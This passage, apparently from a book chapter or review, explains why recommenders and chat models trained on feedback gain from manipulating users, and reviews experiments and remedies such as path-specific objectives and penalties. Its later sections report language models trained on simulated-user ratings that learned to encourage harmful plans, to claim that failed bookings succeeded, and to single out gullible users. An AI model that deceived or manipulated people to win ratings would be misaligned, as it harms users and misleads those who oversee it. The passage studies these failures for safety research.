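A system with a long horizon can therefore increase its reward through an influence on users that is too weak for most studies to detect. A fully short-sighted system, which *MONA* describes as one that gives all later rewards a weight of zero, gains nothing from later effects.

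Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two kinds of recommender on the same simulated users. The users' tastes are points on a circle and drift towards whatever they expect to find engaging. In some parts of the circle users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them there. This is close to Russell's claim that predictable users are worth more to the system. Carroll and colleagues scored the items each user chose in three ways:

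| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those the user would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender got more engagement by moving users into a small region of the circle, where they chose things they would not originally have wanted. The short-sighted recommender moved them in the same direction, but less far. Removing the incentive to plan ahead therefore reduced the change but did not prevent it.

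Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon recommender on a model of users built from past clicks, as a company might do to avoid experimenting on customers. On the original simulated users, this recommender scored 6.40 by users' preferences at the time and −1.24 by their initial preferences. The model captured enough about how preferences change for the recommender to learn to exploit those changes. They say they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will lead a system to do so.

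### When short-sighted training keeps the incentive hidden

These results suggest that short-sighted training is a simple way to hide the incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested this with two tasks so easy that any learner to which the incentive had been revealed would almost certainly pursue it. If a learner behaved well, they could then be fairly sure that the incentive was hidden, and not that the learner was too weak to act on it. They call the tasks unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single components.

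In the supervised test, the system predicts two random numbers at each step and loses points equal to the square of each error. Both numbers average zero, so the best honest prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and, if both numbers have a variance of 1, reduces the expected loss at the next step by 1. A system that took future losses into account would therefore deliberately make a bad prediction to make the next step easier to predict.

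The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting earns it half a point more now but lowers its reward in the next round by a whole point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −1/2. An agent therefore does better by cooperating if it gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one. Krueger and colleagues gave the next round no weight, so they wanted the agent to defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because, as with the right-wing posts in the recommender experiment, the agent gives up reward now to put the world in a state that yields more reward later.

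Plain learners passed both tests. They adjust their behaviour according to the reward they have just received, so their training doesn't connect a move to what happens a round later.

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which many developers use to tune learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At set intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed, even though each was as short-sighted as before and the scoring rule was the same.

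One explanation is that the selection step works on a longer timescale than the learners do. Suppose it compares learners by their reward in the tenth round. A learner that tends to cooperate loses half a point by cooperating in that round but gains a whole point from having cooperated in the ninth, so selection favours it. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer process that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over an interval. The learners began to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one round, as the explanation predicts.

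But population-based training also failed with an interval of a single round, which is too short for it to select for later rewards. This can happen because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so cooperators tend to be in the higher-reward situation. For example, suppose five learners all cooperate and get a reward of 0. One switches to defecting and gets 1/2, so selection copies it over another learner. In the next round, the copy gets 1/2, but the original drops to −1/2 because it has now defected twice in a row. The original now has the lowest reward of the five, so selection replaces it with a copy of the other defector. The three cooperators survive, and defection doesn't spread any further.

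Q-learning can make the same mistake with no population and no weight on later rewards. It keeps an average of what each move has earned. When defecting looks better, the agent defects several times in a row, and every time after the first earns −1/2. This lowers the average for defecting until cooperating looks better again. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent failed, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that includes those five, it failed in ten. It failed only when they gave it a false memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". From an ordinary start it always learned to defect. The problem therefore occurs in Q-learning but depends on the starting point, and the evidence from population-based training is stronger.

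These failures limit what we can conclude from a diagram of a short-sighted objective. The score in the game counts only the present round, so no path runs from the present move through later rounds to the score. The path theorem correctly implies that the agent can't raise that score by influencing the future. Yet training produced agents that behaved as if they could, because the training process had a source of information that the diagram left out. A company would add a similar selection step if it regularly tested several versions of a short-sighted recommender for a month and kept the one with the best figures.

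### The same effect in a simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the current user will click on, and the service puts that article at the top. Users of the same type then become more likely to return if the article interests them and less likely if it doesn't. Either way, their interest in its topic grows at the expense of their other interests. The network learns only from whether it predicted the click correctly.

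The experiment had 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and each trial was repeated without the selection step from the same random starting points. With selection, the learners became accurate sooner, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more in total. Within a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

Drift happened without selection too, and Krueger and colleagues stress that it occurs in this environment "by construction". The result is the additional drift with selection, which can't come from the rules for users because both sets of trials shared them. Learners that are better at predicting might also cause more drift, so the researchers compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Selection was associated with more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but with less drift below it. They infer that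 only fairly strong learners can use the incentive that selection reveals. If this holds for real systems, a small pilot version of a recommender could pass an audit that the full version would fail.

The findings also depend on the rates of change set in the simulation. They hold if the mix of users starts out roughly even and changes faster than individual users' interests do. In the main trials, the rate for the mix was ten times the rate for interests. The simulation is therefore better evidence about driving some users away than about changing the ones who stay.

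### Language models as simulated users

In all these simulations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users respond. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead use a language model to play each user, so nobody has to specify in advance what will influence them.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over 20 characters played by a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each product, election candidate or news story, the model being trained wrote two messages, the characters chose between them, and training reinforced the one most of them preferred. In one method, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages from before and after training for false claims. The table shows results for the method that used comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version,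 minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain in wins (percentage points) | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou told the models to stay truthful, but the rate of harmful content still rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and all the kinds of harmful content they checked for. It is less clear that the false claims won people over. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to apply the test for a control incentive to the reader's belief,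 by keeping a winning message, correcting the false belief, and checking whether the reader still chose the message.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained model. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so what it had learned from simulated customers carried over to real ones. But each customer, simulated or real, saw a pair of messages and made one choice, so the models, unlike the polarising recommender, had no opportunity to change someone first and benefit later.

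Other simulations let users change over time but don't reward the recommender for those changes. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, ran recommenders for 15 rounds on up to 20,000 shoppers simulated by language models. They updated the shoppers' profiles as the shoppers made choices, and retrained the recommenders on those choices after each round. Recommenders that generate a code for the next item narrowed the shoppers' choices, but less than older designs that score a fixed list. This narrowing can happen without an incentive, because a recommender that learns from choices among its own suggestions will tend to repeat those suggestions. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) studies opinions directly, but only over single steps, and its simulated users have no memory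 of earlier posts.

Simulating users with language models also replaces the researchers' assumptions about people with the model's tendencies. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in nearly the same order overall, but they were much worse at matching individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite 40% of the time when it only judged conversations and 32% when it also wrote the user's side, against 25% by chance. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), which uses records from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, likewise found that language models make simulated users too similar to one another and overestimate how much real users engage. If researchers used such simulations to estimate how much a recommender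 gains by changing its users, the estimate would include both errors.

For the study of manipulation, the most serious difference between real and simulated users is how they respond over the course of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues measured how far each side tried to build a personal relationship. When the AI model did more of this, real users did more of it in their next message, and the reverse was also true. Simulated users kept up a high level whatever the model did. A system trained on them couldn't learn that friendliness makes people more attached, so the simulation could lack an incentive that exists with real people. GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly basic simulator, as Kirk and colleagues point out, and newer ones may do better.

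A simulation can also contain an incentive that real people wouldn't create. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training an AI agent to carry out tasks for a simulated user played by a language model. When the researchers made the user's replies less random, the agent earned more reward but became worse at the tasks. They suspect that it had found phrasings that reliably got favourable replies from that model. More varied replies prevented the decline. So if a system learns to manipulate simulated users, researchers need to test its methods on people, as El and Zou did with their sales pitches, before concluding that people would be vulnerable.

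## Experiments that remove the incentive

If a control incentive leads a recommender to change its users, breaking the path from posts through opinion to clicks should reduce the change, and any change that remains must have another cause. Researchers have tried this with worked examples and simulated users. Trying it on real users is harder because removing the incentive requires information about people that companies rarely have.

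### Rewarding predicted clicks

Designers can't stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can choose a score that doesn't depend on the influenced opinion. Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinion, instead of for the user's actual clicks. The diagram then has no path from the influenced opinion to the score, which rules out a control incentive on that opinion.

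In the basic case of the earlier click example, the user starts out calm. A calm user gives balanced posts 5 clicks and provocative posts 4, so the redesigned system shows balanced posts and the user stays calm. The original system showed provocative posts, which stirred the user and got 8 clicks. Cutting the path stops the influence, but the system gets 3 fewer clicks.

Suppose a calm user would click on provocative posts 6 times instead of 4, while the other numbers stay the same. The redesigned system then predicts 6 clicks for provocative posts and 5 for balanced ones, so it shows provocative posts and stirs the user. It still has no control incentive on the user's opinion, because the predicted 6 clicks would be the same whatever the user came to think. Stirring the user is a side effect of showing posts the calm user already preferred. Without the redesign, the system would predict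 8 clicks for provocative posts and 5 for balanced ones, so it would show this user the same posts.

The redesigned system also chooses posts to suit the state users arrive in. A user who is already stirred up gets provocative posts because those score 8 and calmer posts score 7, so the system has no incentive to show anything calmer.

Carey describes a similar design, in which the score is the number of clicks the user would give after seeing posts that change nobody's opinion. The system still has a control incentive on these hypothetical clicks, so it still gains by finding posts the user likes. But nobody can observe these clicks, because real users click according to their actual opinions.

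### When something else stands in for the opinion

In the click example, the redesigned system protects the user if provocative posts would get 4 clicks from a calm user, but not if they would get more than 5. The company's records don't include this number because provocative posts always stir the user, so a prediction model has to estimate it. If the model has learned only that provocative posts get 8 clicks, it may predict 8 for a calm user too, and the system will behave as it did before the redesign.

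Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman made this objection in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), using the example of a mobile game. An AI system chooses an opponent for a new player and earns money when the player buys equipment. It can pick a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon, so that the player loses, credits the weapon for the opponent's win and buys one. To remove the incentive, the designers reward the system for the purchases it would predict if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match, "everything else being equal".

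This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better. Losing to either teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the ranking of the two swords differs. Once the original ranking is restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. A player who loses to a mace also starts to learn how to use one, so skill and ranking change together. Nobody in the data has learned about maces while keeping the original ranking. Two models can therefore agree on everything that has happened and disagree about the one case the redesign needs:

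| What the player learns and believes | Purchase if ranking decides | Purchase if skill decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sword skills, original ranking | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace skills, new ranking | Mace | Mace |
| Mace skills, original ranking (never observed) | Longsword | Mace |

If the system has learned that skill decides, restoring the original ranking has no effect, and the system still pushes the mace on the player. Skill has become a *proxy* for the ranking, a variable that carries much of the same information. Armstrong and Gorman expect proxies to weaken the redesign in most realistic cases.

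More data would help only if it included the missing case, and the people who provide that case may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who learns to use the mace, never notices which weapon is stronger, and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

The designers agreed that a system without a control incentive can still influence people as a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem went further, because a system that relies on a proxy can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player.

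### Holtman's reply

Koen Holtman, who had developed similar designs for systems that make many decisions, defended the approach in comments on Armstrong and Gorman's post. In his example, a site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the first time they don't follow a suggestion. The user follows a suggestion about cats half the time. They follow the first suggestion about pandas only 40% of the time, but reading that post makes them so keen on pandas that they follow every later suggestion about them.

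We can work out the expected clicks for each plan:

| Plan | Expected clicks with real changes in opinion | Expected clicks predicted from the original opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.66 |

An ordinary click-maximiser shows pandas, while the redesigned system shows cats. Holtman describes this as a kind of short-sightedness that makes the system under-invest in changing the user. He accepts that some influence will remain; for example, if every available post changes people's opinions, no way of choosing between them can prevent it. He prefers to say that the design "suppresses" the incentive.

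Holtman also redrew the diagram of the mobile game. Designers who worry that skill will act as a proxy for ranking can add skill to the diagram and also fix it at its original value. The system would then predict purchases by a player who had learned nothing about maces, and the mace would lose its advantage. Designers could fix other variables too, but each one they fix makes the system less able to raise purchases. Holtman remarks that at some point choosing opponents at random would be easier.

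This answer works only for proxies the designers have thought of, and a large prediction model trained on everything a user does has many possible proxies to use.

Holtman sees a more ordinary problem with the model of the user's original opinion. One person's clicks are rarely enough to build it, so a company has to pool the records of many users, most of whom have already been reading its posts. This makes it hard to separate what people thought before reading the posts from what they came to think. Training the model on only one post per user would avoid this, but the company would have to discard most of its data, and its recommendations might get much worse.

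### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis introduces a concept that covers side effects too. There is an *impact incentive* on a variable *X* if every optimal policy leaves *X* in a noticeably different condition from the one a chosen baseline policy would have left it in:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\delta(X^{\pi^*},\, X^{\pi'})\,\big] > c$$

Here π* is an optimal policy, π' is the baseline policy, δ measures the distance between the two values of *X*, and *c* is a threshold that the analyst sets.

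The baseline policy shows balanced posts, and the distance between two policies is 1 if one leaves the user calm and the other leaves them stirred. In the version of the click example where the redesign fails, the optimal policy shows provocative posts, so the distance from the baseline is 1 and there is an impact incentive on the user's opinion for any threshold below 1. In the basic case, the redesigned system shows balanced posts, so the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive. The concept of an impact incentive therefore distinguishes two cases that the test for a control incentive does not.

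A diagram admits an impact incentive on *X* if the decision can affect both *X* and the score, even when *X* has no effect on the score. For a recommender, the diagram can rule out an impact incentive on opinion only if posts don't influence opinion at all. The path theorem was useful because it could rule out an incentive without any numbers, but it largely loses that advantage once we count side effects.

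The result also depends on the baseline. If we compared the system with a feed that was already provocative, we would find no impact on this user.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea behind predicted clicks to systems that make a series of decisions. They divide the world into a robust part, for which designers can write a reasonable reward, and a *delicate state*, for which a good reward is hard to write and which deliberate action can easily harm. A person's political views may qualify as delicate because it seems wrong for a company to rank them. A share price may also qualify, since the law may forbid a trading program from trying to move it.

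A *path-specific objective* gives the system no credit for effects that run through the delicate state. To score a possible action *a*, the designers do the following:

1. Choose a default action *ā*, and assume some policy π for all later decisions.
2. Work out how the delicate state *Z* would develop after the default action.
3. Calculate the score as if *Z* had developed that way, while everything else responds to *a*.

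Leaving out a constant that is the same for every action, the objective is

$$U_{\pi,\;a,\;Z_{\bar a}}$$

This is the same kind of nested counterfactual as in the definition of a control incentive, where an analyst compares 8 actual clicks with the 4 that provocative posts would get from a user who had stayed calm. Here, the system receives the 4 as its reward. Since *Z* now takes its default values whatever the system does, no path runs from the action through *Z* to the score, so the path theorem rules out a control incentive.

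The designers also have to choose how to work out *Z* in the second step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines:

| Baseline | Assumption about the delicate state | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It develops as it would under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | It follows a rule the designers have written | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
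| Fixed | It stays as it is | A record of it, and little natural change |

The choice of baseline matters when people would have changed anyway. Suppose an election campaign will stir the user whatever they read. With a fixed baseline, the system plans for a calm user and shows balanced posts, which score 5 against 4 for provocative ones. With a policy baseline that takes the campaign into account, it plans for a stirred user and shows provocative posts, which score 8 against 7 for balanced ones. The system is then responding to a change it didn't cause, which is what Farquhar and colleagues want, although some designers might prefer the balanced feed.

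None of the baselines may depend, even indirectly, on the action the system is considering. If designers set *Z* to the values that the system's own actions produce, the result would be the ordinary objective.

### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route takes so much time that the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short route would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the river and take the short route.

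An ordinary agent barges through the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent, with a fixed baseline, calculates as if the person will stay on the path. This makes the short way worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. The lower score is deliberate, because the reward doesn't count the person's welfare. Under a fuller reward that deducts 11 for barging, the same choices would earn the ordinary agent −1 and the path-specific agent 1.

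The person's position can still affect what the agent does. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a clumsy agent that acts at random a tenth of the time. It occasionally pushed the person by accident and then took the open path. It averaged 1.43 on the original reward and 0.9 on the fuller one.

An agent trained this way has no reason to push anyone or to take care not to. Because the example has no penalty for delay, pushing the person and then going the long way also scores 1 under the path-specific calculation. Designers who wanted the agent to avoid the person would have to add something to the reward, but the method is meant for cases where they can't specify what to add.

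Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. If the designers of the tutoring system put students' beliefs about maths in the delicate state, the system would get no credit for teaching. The system in the deception experiment described earlier learned nothing for the same reason.

### Why experiments can't measure the effect over several steps

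Suppose Monday's posts make a user visit the site more often. On Tuesday, the extra visits produce more clicks and also change the user's political views. The designers are happy for the system to get clicks from extra visits but treat the user's political views as delicate.

Calculating the path-specific score requires knowing how many clicks the site would get on Tuesday from a frequent visitor with the political views of an infrequent one. The calculation uses the real number of visits for the direct effect on clicks and, at the same time, the default number for the effect on the user's views. An experimenter can make a person visit often or seldom, but can't do both to the same person on the same day. Comparing different people doesn't solve the problem, because frequent visitors whose views haven't changed may be unusual in other ways that affect their clicks.

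Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which shows that no experiment can identify an effect with this structure without further assumptions. The difficulty doesn't arise over a single step, and researchers have since tried training language models with such short horizons. Over several steps, designers can assume that the random influences on different variables are independent, or they can simulate the same user twice with the same random influences. Carey is fairly hopeful about real recommenders, because gradual shifts in what someone clicks on may reveal how their opinions are changing, given reasonable assumptions about how people choose.

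### The news feed without the incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Because the selection step reveals the incentive in that simulation, they changed only the selection score, calculating it as if users' interests had followed one of the three baselines.

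Across 100 runs with different random starting points, all three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline, which assumed random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as before. Loyalty also changed about as fast as before, which the researchers intended. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

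The drift didn't stop, however. Some occurred even when the service recommended articles at random, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender adds to the drift without any incentive to do so, because it keeps showing each user the same topics. The incentive explains only the drift that disappeared when the researchers changed the selection score.

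Cutting the path removed some of the influence without changing accuracy. This supports the theory, because it suggests that the selected learners had been gaining from changes in users' interests. Cutting the path is less encouraging as a way to protect people, because much of what happens to users in this simulation doesn't depend on the incentive. The researchers were also able to replace users' interests with baseline values because the software stored those interests as numbers. A real news service would have to estimate them from clicks, and using such proxies could cause the problem that Armstrong and Gorman describe.

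### Stability

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability*. They compare a stable but delicate state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a hammer. Similarly, making a programmer type a project's name before deleting it prevents accidental deletions but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the project.

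The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while many others try to persuade them. This is a hypothesis about people, and no diagram can confirm it. One example of ordinary behaviour with bad results shows that a state is unstable, but it is hard to see what would prove a state stable. Anything that can be deliberately manipulated could, in principle, suffer the same harm by chance, so stability is a matter of degree.

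Farquhar and colleagues give an example of how it could fail. The posts that someone finds most interesting, given what they already believe, may also be the ones that would radicalise them. This happened in the click example, when the calm user's clicks on provocative posts rose from 4 to 6.

The same condition applies to several other remedies, though the researchers who proposed them did not state it. Predicting clicks from the user's original opinion amounts to a path-specific objective with a fixed baseline. Scoring a system on the feedback people would have given if it had done nothing is close to using a policy baseline. All of these designs remove a reason to influence people and assume that unmotivated influence is benign. Removing the incentive will therefore achieve little in a real recommender if a post's appeal to an unchanged user is strongly linked to its power to change that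 user.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, a remedy that doesn't require a model of anyone's opinions. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they all move to a different copy after each step. A learner that changes its environment for later gain has therefore usually left that copy by the time the gain arrives.

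In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the later benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner enters that copy of the environment next. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's chance of being selected. Context swapping was effective in both of the paper's simple tests.

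Swapping learners between audiences didn't work well in the simulated news service. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison there, users' interests drifted more slowly at first, because learners that keep changing audiences take longer to learn. But exposure to many audiences also made the learners more accurate in the end. More accurate recommendations show people the same topics more often, so users' interests eventually drifted further than they did without swapping.

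Farquhar and colleagues see context swapping as an imperfect policy baseline. A path-specific objective recalculates at each decision what would have happened to the same users, whereas swapping gives the learner different users, who have been drifting separately since training began. Learners also eventually return to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

The method had passed its tests on simple tasks before it failed. Those tasks measured only whether learners pursued the incentive, and a better learner could not accidentally do more damage in them. The failure shows that a remedy can pass such a test and still leave users worse off in a setting where accuracy itself changes people.

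### Penalising the change itself

If side effects are the main worry, designers can penalise the system for changing people, whatever the reason for the change. Carroll and colleagues tried this with the simulated users whose tastes drift around a circle. For each item a user chooses, their penalised recommender receives a reward that is the sum of three scores: the item's value according to the user's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and their *natural preferences*, meaning those they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that moves people far from both their initial and natural preferences gets lower scores on the last two.

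Ideally, natural preferences would be those of a person who could see everything available and decide freely how to develop. No such person exists to collect data from, so Carroll and colleagues settled for random recommendations, which at least don't depend on the recommender's choices.

They trained long-horizon recommenders with and without the penalty, either on the simulated users directly or on a model of those users learned from past clicks:

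| Preferences used to score the items | Trained on users, no penalty | Trained on users, penalty | Trained on the model, no penalty | Trained on the model, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| The user's at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| The user's natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 | −1.83 | 4.43 |
| Total, as published | 6.33 | 16.05 | 3.36 | 15.52 |

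With the penalty, users ended up with items they would have valued by their original tastes, but engagement fell by about 30% when the recommender trained directly on users. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalised long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 for engagement, lower than the 5.71 scored by the short-sighted recommender with no penalty.

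The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the total, so its rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Plots give some separate support, showing that users' tastes stayed closer to their initial and natural preferences with the penalty.

The results for the learned model matter most in practice, because a company can't observe users' preferences directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a network to estimate a user's preferences from past clicks. They used an assumed rule for how people choose to turn each estimate into a predicted click, and trained the network until its predictions matched the recorded clicks. The network can then simulate how the same user would respond to an undeployed recommender.

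The user model correctly scored both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalised ones and overestimated the worst of the four. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the model, it estimated a total of 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. A company could use such a model to spot a large difference between two recommenders, but it would be unwise to rely on it to decide whether either was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users would probably be harder to model, because people's preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect a feed to contain.

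### Two remedies that pull in different directions

A penalty can work in cases where scoring on predicted clicks does not. In the click example, suppose we still score the system on actual clicks but deduct more than 3 for stirring up the user. Provocative posts then score less than 5 and balanced posts score 5, so the system shows balanced posts. It does so whether a calm user would give provocative posts 4 clicks or 6.

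But the penalty works by making the score depend on the user's opinion. As Carey points out, this creates a control incentive to keep that opinion near the baseline. If a friend or a news event changes the user's opinion, the system now gains by moving it back toward the baseline. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a recommender that actively tries to keep people's preferences static, and they combined several scores partly to avoid this.

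Carey recommends choosing between the remedies according to what the designers are worried about. A path-specific objective suits designers who want to stop the system from manipulating people but are happy for users to discover new interests. A penalty suits designers who know how the variable should behave and want the system to keep it that way. For example, they might want a recommender to hold back posts from political activists who are trying to radicalise its users. A recommender with no incentive to influence its users' opinions would not do this.

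Penalties can also be easier to calculate. Designers can give two feeds to different groups of users and compare how opinions are distributed in each group. They don't need to know what a particular person would have thought under the other feed, the quantity that makes path-specific objectives so hard to estimate.

Both remedies need a baseline, and random recommendations are less neutral than they seem. In the earlier calculation for the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, seven right-wing posts were enough to polarise the strong-left user as far as the rules allow. Thirty random posts would include about ten right-wing ones. The random feed would therefore polarise this user as much as the recommender that learned to do it for clicks. With that feed as the baseline, a penalty measured from the user's natural preferences would be small.

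## Experiments on language models trained for approval

A chat model such as ChatGPT first learns to predict text that people have written. Its developers then train it on people's judgments of its replies, a method known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The judges may be paid annotators or ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. The decision in this second stage is the reply, and the diagram has this path:

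reply → person's belief or mood → rating → training reward

Another arrow goes directly from the reply to the rating, because people also rate replies highly simply for being useful. By the path theorem, the diagram admits a control incentive on the person's beliefs and feelings.

A recommender chooses from posts that other people have written, but a chat model can write any sentence, including a false one about what it has just done. It often has more information about the person too, because people describe their problems to it. Unlike the recommender that polarised its simulated users, it can also influence someone and be rewarded within a single reply, for example by falsely reporting a successful booking and getting a thumbs up. Short-sighted training therefore wouldn't remove the incentive.

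During training, developers usually score new replies with a *reward model*, which is trained on people's past ratings to predict new ones, rather than having a person judge every reply. As with the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, a reply then can't earn a higher score by changing the reader's mind, but the score still reflects what impressed people in the past. If flattery impressed them, the chat model will probably learn to flatter.

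The diagram describes the training process. The finished model may have high ratings as its goal, or it may only have habits that earned high ratings during training. A chat model that flatters may also be imitating flattery in human text, so its behavior is weak evidence that training on ratings caused the flattery. Comparing it with a model trained the same way, except that flattery didn't raise ratings, would give better evidence.

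### Four settings with simulated users

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues ran the first close test in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024 with safety training already in place, and trained it on ratings from users played by language models. There were four settings:

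| Setting | Situation | What raises the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels tempted by, say, drink or theft | Supporting the temptation | To encourage the user |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | The user doing it, because it then goes well | To leave out the drawbacks |
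| Political questions | A user's question reveals their politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the model held a batch of conversations, each one or two replies long, and a simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. An algorithm called KTO then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated this with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

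Before training, the model behaved well in most conversations, though it sometimes gave bad advice about risky actions and already tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wanted to hear that it was all right to take medicines from work and sell them, and the trained model called the plan clever. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

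The booking assistant gets a higher rating by changing what the user believes. Suppose it sent the same false message, but the user believed the booking had failed, as they would have after an honest message. The rating would presumably drop, so there is a control incentive on the user's belief. The therapy user already wants encouragement, so the model gets a high rating by supplying it and doesn't need to change what the user believes or wants. That encouragement may still do far more damage than a lie about a flight.

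The researchers built some of these incentives in. Their booking tool always fails, and they concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out well for the user. We can therefore learn little about real products from the rates of harm. It is more informative that the model learned the high-scoring replies by trial and error under a simple training method, even though its earlier safety training pushed the other way.

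### When only a few users reward harm

Williams and colleagues call users *gameable* if a system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Not everyone who seeks therapy is gameable, so the researchers mixed gameable users with others who gave high ratings to sound advice. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately.

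An invented example shows why a small share of gameable users is enough to make targeted encouragement pay off in ratings. Suppose every user rates sensible advice 6, while gameable users rate encouragement 9 and the others rate it 2. A model that can't tell users apart gets a higher average rating from encouragement only if more than about 57% of users are gameable. If it can tell them apart, it gains even when only 2% are gameable, because it can encourage those users and advise the rest, although its average rating rises only from 6 to 6.06.

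A company would hardly notice a gain of 0.06 in its overall figures, but training can magnify the incentive behind it. Only the top-rated 6.25% of conversations served as good examples, so a group that accounts for 2% of all conversations could supply almost a third of those examples if it gave the highest ratings.

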